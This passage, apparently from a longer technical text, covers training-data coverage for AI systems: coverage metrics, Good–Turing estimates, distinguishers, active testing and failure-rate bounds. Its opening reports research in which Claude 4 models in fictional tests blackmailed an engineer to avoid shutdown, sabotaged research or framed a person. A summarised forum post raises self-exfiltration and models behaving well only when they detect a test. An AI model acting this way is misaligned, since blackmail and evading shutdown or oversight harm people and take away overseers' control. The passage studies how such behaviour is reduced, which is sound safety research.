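Developers also fine-tune language models to behave safely, and that training can leave gaps. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened largely because nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations with a user, while in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools. They also considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged the misbehaviour, but continuing those parts reduced it.

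One experiment tested whether more varied training data would help. Researchers took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions, leaving the request unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, mixing these versions into the training produced a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on the tests.

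Kutasov and colleagues also compared training data that closely resembled the tests with data that didn't. In the tests, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
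| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the scenarios that resembled the tests, with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Similarity to the test was therefore not all that mattered. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. This looks different from the model facing a dilemma itself, but similar reasons apply in both situations, so an embedding that mostly captures the form of a conversation would be a poor guide to what each example teaches.

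The advice set contained only one kind of conversation, so the result does not simply favour broad data. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles. The quality of the responses therefore mattered more than the choice of situation.

Other work by Anthropic, from May 2026, suggests that narrow fine-tuning data can be enough if a model is first trained on documents about its specification, a description of the values and behaviour intended for it. After this training, fine-tuning on simple conversations, each with a single request and reply, could improve behaviour in complicated tasks with tools. In a toy version, researchers gave two models different specifications and then fine-tuned both on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models then expressed different values in areas such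 as art and transport. The coverage of the fine-tuning examples cannot explain this difference, since the examples were identical.

### Which dimensions to broaden

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, argues that developers should extend safety training beyond the decisions they expect a model to face. For example, a model might have to decide whether to help copy itself out of its developer's control, or how to respond to a strong argument that its real goal differs from its instructions. The post recommends training on such decisions directly instead of relying on good behaviour in small tasks to carry over.

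The post illustrates two kinds of breadth with a network that learns to recognise forks. Adding forks with two or six tines broadens a relevant dimension, because the number of tines affects whether something is a fork. Varying the lighting or the pattern on the handle broadens an irrelevant dimension, which teaches the network to ignore it. For a language model, the decision is relevant, while the length and setting of the conversation usually aren't. According to the post, including a small proportion of much broader examples would probably add little to the cost of training.

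The main objection is that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. Examples of forks can be spaced by number of tines, but a conversation is a sequence of tokens with no obvious scale along which to space examples. There are also far too many possible dimensions to cover them all, for the reason given earlier about cubes in high dimensions, and some of the important ones may be hard to notice. If every training example rewards honesty in situations where someone could detect a lie, the examples fit "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" equally well. Adding examples on new subjects would not separate the two rules unless some of them included situations where nobody could detect a lie.

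Strange scenarios could also look artificial, so that a model learns to behave well only when it recognises a test. The post also describes a danger in training about goals. If the rest of the training rewards a model for seeking power, the model may later reason its way out of the conclusion, learned from a few examples, that it is merely a helpful assistant.

The experiment with unused tools supports the argument for broadening irrelevant dimensions, at least on a small scale. But Kutasov and colleagues knew to vary the tools because earlier models had misbehaved in tasks that used them. Similarly, Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as that in the cybersecurity incidents it assessed in 2026, and it has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The assessment reported that one of the underlying faults, biased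 reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and suggested that updated training environments were the reason.

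## Checking whether coverage is sufficient

A carefully selected training set may still miss some of what the system will meet. To check its coverage, developers need a random sample of operating inputs that played no part in the selection.

### Distance to the nearest label

The developers measure the distance from each sampled input to the nearest labelled example, then calculate the share of inputs within a chosen distance δ. The sample should come from new drives, because the selection rule has already placed labels close to the pool's frames. For TTCov, Chang and colleagues counted the selected examples that lie near an operating input, but that count is not a substitute for the share of inputs near a labelled example.

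Calculating this share takes no labels. If the developers also label the sample, they can plot the system's error rate against distance. Suppose 2,000 frames give these results:

| Distance to nearest label | Frames | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,700 | 17 | 1% |
| 1 to 2 | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| Over 2 | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Coverage is 85% with δ = 1 and 97% with δ = 2. If new labels cut the error rate on the 300 more distant frames to 1%, the total number of errors in the table would fall from 41 to 20, and most of those 20 would be on frames that already have a label nearby.

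If the error rate is about the same at every distance, the features are probably measuring the wrong thing, such as brightness instead of water depth, and more labels chosen by that distance would help little. The developers should first check that they have enough distant frames to detect a difference in error rate. With 12 errors in 60 frames, the true rate could be from about 12% to 32%.

A high overall share can hide a gap in a rare condition such as flooding. Calculating the share separately for each known condition, and looking at the most distant frames by eye, can reveal such gaps.

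### Estimating what has never been seen

A sample can also indicate how much is missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The developers sort n operating inputs into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once, f₁. Then

chance that the next input is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

If 50 of 10,000 operating inputs belong to kinds seen only once, the next input has about a 0.5% chance of being of an unseen kind. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains this estimate by removing each input from the sample in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. The kind will be missing only if it appeared once, so the share of inputs that would have been new is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of inputs.

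The estimate applies to a labelled set that includes every kind found in the sample. It does not show what the missing kinds are or how much harm they could do.

The Good–Turing rule assumes that all inputs, including the next one, are drawn independently from the same distribution. Video frames are not independent. Suppose 10,000 frames come from 100 scenes, each of a different kind and 100 frames long. No kind appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next input is of a new kind is zero, although every scene so far has shown a new kind. Counting scenes instead of frames gives 100%. To correct for this, Pananjady and colleagues leave out a frame's neighbours in time along with the frame itself, then check whether its kind appears among the remaining frames.

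Distribution shift violates the second assumption. For example, an estimate from a sample collected in a dry summer may be close to zero, but it will be wrong once the first autumn storm arrives.

Whether coverage looks sufficient also depends on how finely the developers divide inputs into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea to kinds with too few examples and tried it on data from wearable motion sensors. They counted 14 kinds by activity alone, 44 after adding the sensor's tilt and 78 after adding the intensity of movement. The share of data in kinds with too few examples rose each time. In another set of sensor data, divided more finely still, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. A fine enough division would produce 95% in almost any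 dataset, so the match is weaker evidence of a general problem than they suggest. A more useful division separates inputs only where the difference could change the correct output.

Pal and colleagues' experiments also used each kind's observed frequency as its probability, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero. The Good–Turing rule corrects this error. It estimates the chance of meeting a kind with fewer than five examples as the share of the sample that belongs to kinds seen *at most* five times.

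### Telling training inputs from operating inputs

Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from operating inputs, using equal numbers of each. The classifier outputs c, the probability that an input is an operating input. If c is accurate, c/(1 − c) is the ratio of the operating density to the training density, which is the importance weight described earlier. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* uses this method to correct the output of generative models.

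A classifier should easily tell a training set chosen for coverage from operating inputs. Suppose the set has 300 labels for each kind of road, while the roads met in use are 90% dry, 9% wet and 1% flooded. The ideal classifier then gives c, the probability that an input came from use, as 0.73 for dry roads, 0.21 for wet and 0.03 for flooded. It is right 78% of the time, even though every kind of road has plenty of labels, because its overall accuracy reflects how closely the training mix matches the mix in use. Operating inputs with c close to 1 indicate a gap in coverage, since c = 0.99 means that such inputs are 99 times as common in use as in training.

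Christiano proposed a classifier of this kind, called a distinguisher, in another Arbital essay, *Synthesizing training data*. It learns from the training and operating inputs of previous days. If it assigns more than 99% probability to a new input being an operating input, the system stops and warns the user. Christiano adds that the distinguisher has to be as perceptive as the system it guards, because otherwise the system might react to a difference that the distinguisher misses.

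However, harmless details can reveal that an input is not from the training set. Today's frames are all later than the training frames, so a visible calendar or timestamp is enough to separate them perfectly. The distinguisher would then reject all of today's frames, including those of ordinary dry roads, because it is trained to find any difference, whether or not the difference affects how to drive. The differences can also be subtle. *Learning features to compare distributions* describes a trained discriminator that detected differences between real and computer-generated handwritten digits that people could not find.

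Removing timestamps is an easy first step. The developers can also label some of the rejected frames. If the system performs as well on them as on other frames, the difference is probably harmless.

Christiano suggests two more learners. A *synthesizer* alters old data to look like future data and adds the results to the training set. A *censor* hides as little of each operating input as it can while ensuring that the distinguisher still assigns at least a 1% probability to the input having come from training. For example, nobody can forge the digital signature on a future message, but the censor could hide it. Hiding details can also remove information the learner needs, such as the date on a day when a speed limit changes. Christiano calls the scheme "not very good" and offers it mainly as evidence that there is no theoretical barrier to solving the problem.

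### Why novel examples make an unfair test

Suppose the system's error rate is 0.5% on dry roads, 2% on wet roads and 20% on flooded ones. Its average error in use is 0.83%, but a test set with equal numbers of each would give 7.5%. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that actively chosen examples generally make the error look too high, because selection rules favour unusual and difficult inputs. If the system has also trained on those examples, its error on them may instead look too low. Developers therefore have to keep the test examples separate from the training set, however they choose them.

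The simplest repair is a separate random sample of operating inputs. Farquhar and colleagues' alternative is to weight each chosen example according to its chance of selection. For the m-th of M examples from a test pool of N, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the chance of picking that example at that step. If every remaining example is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the test set, v is roughly 1/(Nq), so an example with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much.

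Reweighting requires every example in the pool to have some chance of selection. Farthest-first selection gives all but one of them no chance at each step, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest mixing in random picks. But this can waste most of the labels. If a tenth of 1,000 picks are random and the pool has two million frames, each random pick gets a weight of about 10 and each farthest-first pick a weight close to zero. The estimate then depends almost entirely on about 100 random frames, which the developers could have drawn without reweighting. Rules that spread their choices more widely, such as sampling in inverse proportion to density, suit reweighting better.

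Even then, the better test set depends on which error a project needs to estimate, and a project that needs both the average error and the flood error needs both kinds of test set. With 900 tests and the error rates above, a random sample estimates average error with a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points, against 0.37 for a reweighted set with 300 tests of each road type. But the random sample contains only about nine floods, so its estimate of the flood error has a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with 2.3 for the evenly split set.

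Choosing tests well can also make the estimate of average loss more accurate. If each example's chance of selection were proportional to the system's loss on it, the reweighted estimate would be exact. Nobody knows those losses in advance, so Berrada, Kossen and colleagues predicted them with a second model in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). On text-classification tasks, the estimation error was 32% lower on average than with randomly chosen tests.

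Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that similar weighting failed to beat random tests when models wrote longer answers. An example that was easy for the second model was unlikely to be selected and so had a large weight, which meant that a mistake on it could dominate the estimate. They did better by sorting the questions into groups by how much a smaller model's answers varied, then drawing at random within each group. This lowered the squared error by up to 28%.

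Weighting the *training* examples in the same way is less useful. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped linear regression but slightly harmed some neural networks, because the extra emphasis on unusual examples had partly offset overfitting.

### What a clean test proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent random tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 tests, this limit is 0.1%. For very small samples, 3/n slightly overstates the limit. It gives 15% for 20 tests, while the exact limit in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is 13.9%.

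Many published safety tests are too small for the claims people might base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a language model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, at 95% confidence. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts on average would have a 59% chance of passing that test.

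Road deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot show, before release, that autonomous vehicles are safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

A low limit on the failure rate can also allow many failures if the system is used often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At half a million trips a week, a failure rate of 0.1% per trip would mean 500 failed trips a week.

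A low overall limit can hide frequent failures in a rare condition. Establishing a 1% limit on the failure rate in floods requires testing 300 random floods without a failure, and finding that many takes about 30,000 random frames. Frames from a test track can't replace these, because they are not a random sample of the floods that cars meet on real roads.

### QUESTS: judging atomic datasets

Researchers who model the forces between atoms have tried several such checks on finished datasets. Schwalbe-Koda, Hamel and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free estimation of completeness, uncertainties, and outliers in atomistic machine learning*, introduced QUESTS, which judges a dataset without training a model on it. It describes each atom's surroundings by the distances to and between its nearest neighbours, then calculates the entropy of the whole set:

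H = −(1/n) Σᵢ log[(1/n) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

Here k is a similarity that is 1 for identical surroundings and falls towards 0 as they become more different. H is 0 if all n surroundings are identical and log n if they are all completely different.

H levels off as researchers add examples from one source, but this shows only that more examples from that source would add little. For benzene, a stiff and symmetrical molecule, H leveled off within 100 samples, while for aspirin it was still rising slightly at 10,000. The gap between the current H and its estimated final value had a correlation of 0.89 with the errors of trained models. Pooling training sets of 50 and 1,000 samples raised that correlation, but the pattern also held at a fixed size for every molecule except ethanol.

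QUESTS also compares new surroundings y with an existing set:

novelty(y) = −log Σⱼ k(y, xⱼ)

It counts y as novel if the result is positive, which happens when the similarities add up to less than 1. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues trained models on one group of carbon structures and tested them on others. Errors were below 10% of the average force where few of the test surroundings were novel, but sometimes exceeded 100% where most were. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Willimetz and Grajciar, 2025) found that a similar score based on nearest neighbours closely matched the level of disagreement among separately trained models.

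In a simulation of 32.5 million tantalum atoms, however, force errors were no higher for novel surroundings than for familiar ones. The features were not at fault, because the novelty score identified disordered regions that had formed in this simulation but never appeared in the reference simulation. The force errors did not reveal those regions. A flat plot of error against novelty can therefore mean that the developers are measuring the wrong error.

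Entropy can mislead when the aim is coverage. Suppose a set has 98 identical dry frames, one wet and one flooded. Its entropy is 0.11, and adding 900 more dry frames lowers it to 0.02, though the set has lost nothing. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues therefore also measure diversity, which divides each example's contribution by the total similarity of the set to it:

D = log Σᵢ [1 / Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

Each kind of road now counts once, so D is log 3 before and after. In an aluminium dataset that other researchers had built over more than 40 rounds of active learning, entropy peaked at about round 12 and then fell, while diversity kept rising.

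### When to stop labelling

Software testers already use the Good–Turing rule to decide when to stop testing. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a program fed random inputs to other software, and the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. The tester stops when the remaining risk is acceptable, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers set that threshold.

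A driving project could decide, before it starts labelling, that at least 99% of fresh inputs in each known condition must lie within δ of a labelled example, that the Good–Turing estimate must be below 0.1%, and that a random test must support the failure rate the project needs. The right thresholds depend on how much harm a failure does and how often the system will run.

A low share of novel examples in the latest batch is a weaker reason to stop, because those few may be the most important ones for the project. In the aluminium dataset, fewer than 5% of new surroundings were novel after the third round, yet diversity kept growing for dozens more rounds.

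Repeated testing can also produce a pass by luck. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. If the developers retest after each of ten batches, with new tests each time but no real improvement in the system, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40%. Keeping that chance near 5% would require each attempt to pass about 5,300 tests without a failure. Reusing the old tests after fixing the failures they revealed provides much weaker evidence, because the developers have fitted the system to those tests.

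### Failures that distance cannot reveal

A system can pass all the distance checks and still fail on inputs very close to its labelled examples, such as floods that look like wet roads. QUESTS has a similar problem because its features leave out the chemical element. It treats two atoms with identically arranged neighbours as the same, even if they are different elements and experience different forces.

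Developers can find these errors only by labeling operating inputs close to existing examples. This is one reason to label the whole random sample in the first check, not just its distant frames. If the error rate is high at short distances, the developers need better features or more closely spaced labels.

Random sampling may still take a long time to find a rare pair of this kind. If developers can guess which detail matters, they can film the same stretch of road at several water depths and check that the car's behaviour changes at the right depth. Wrong labels need a different check, such as having a second person label some of the same frames, because a system that has learned a mistaken label will seem correct in any test that repeats the mistake.
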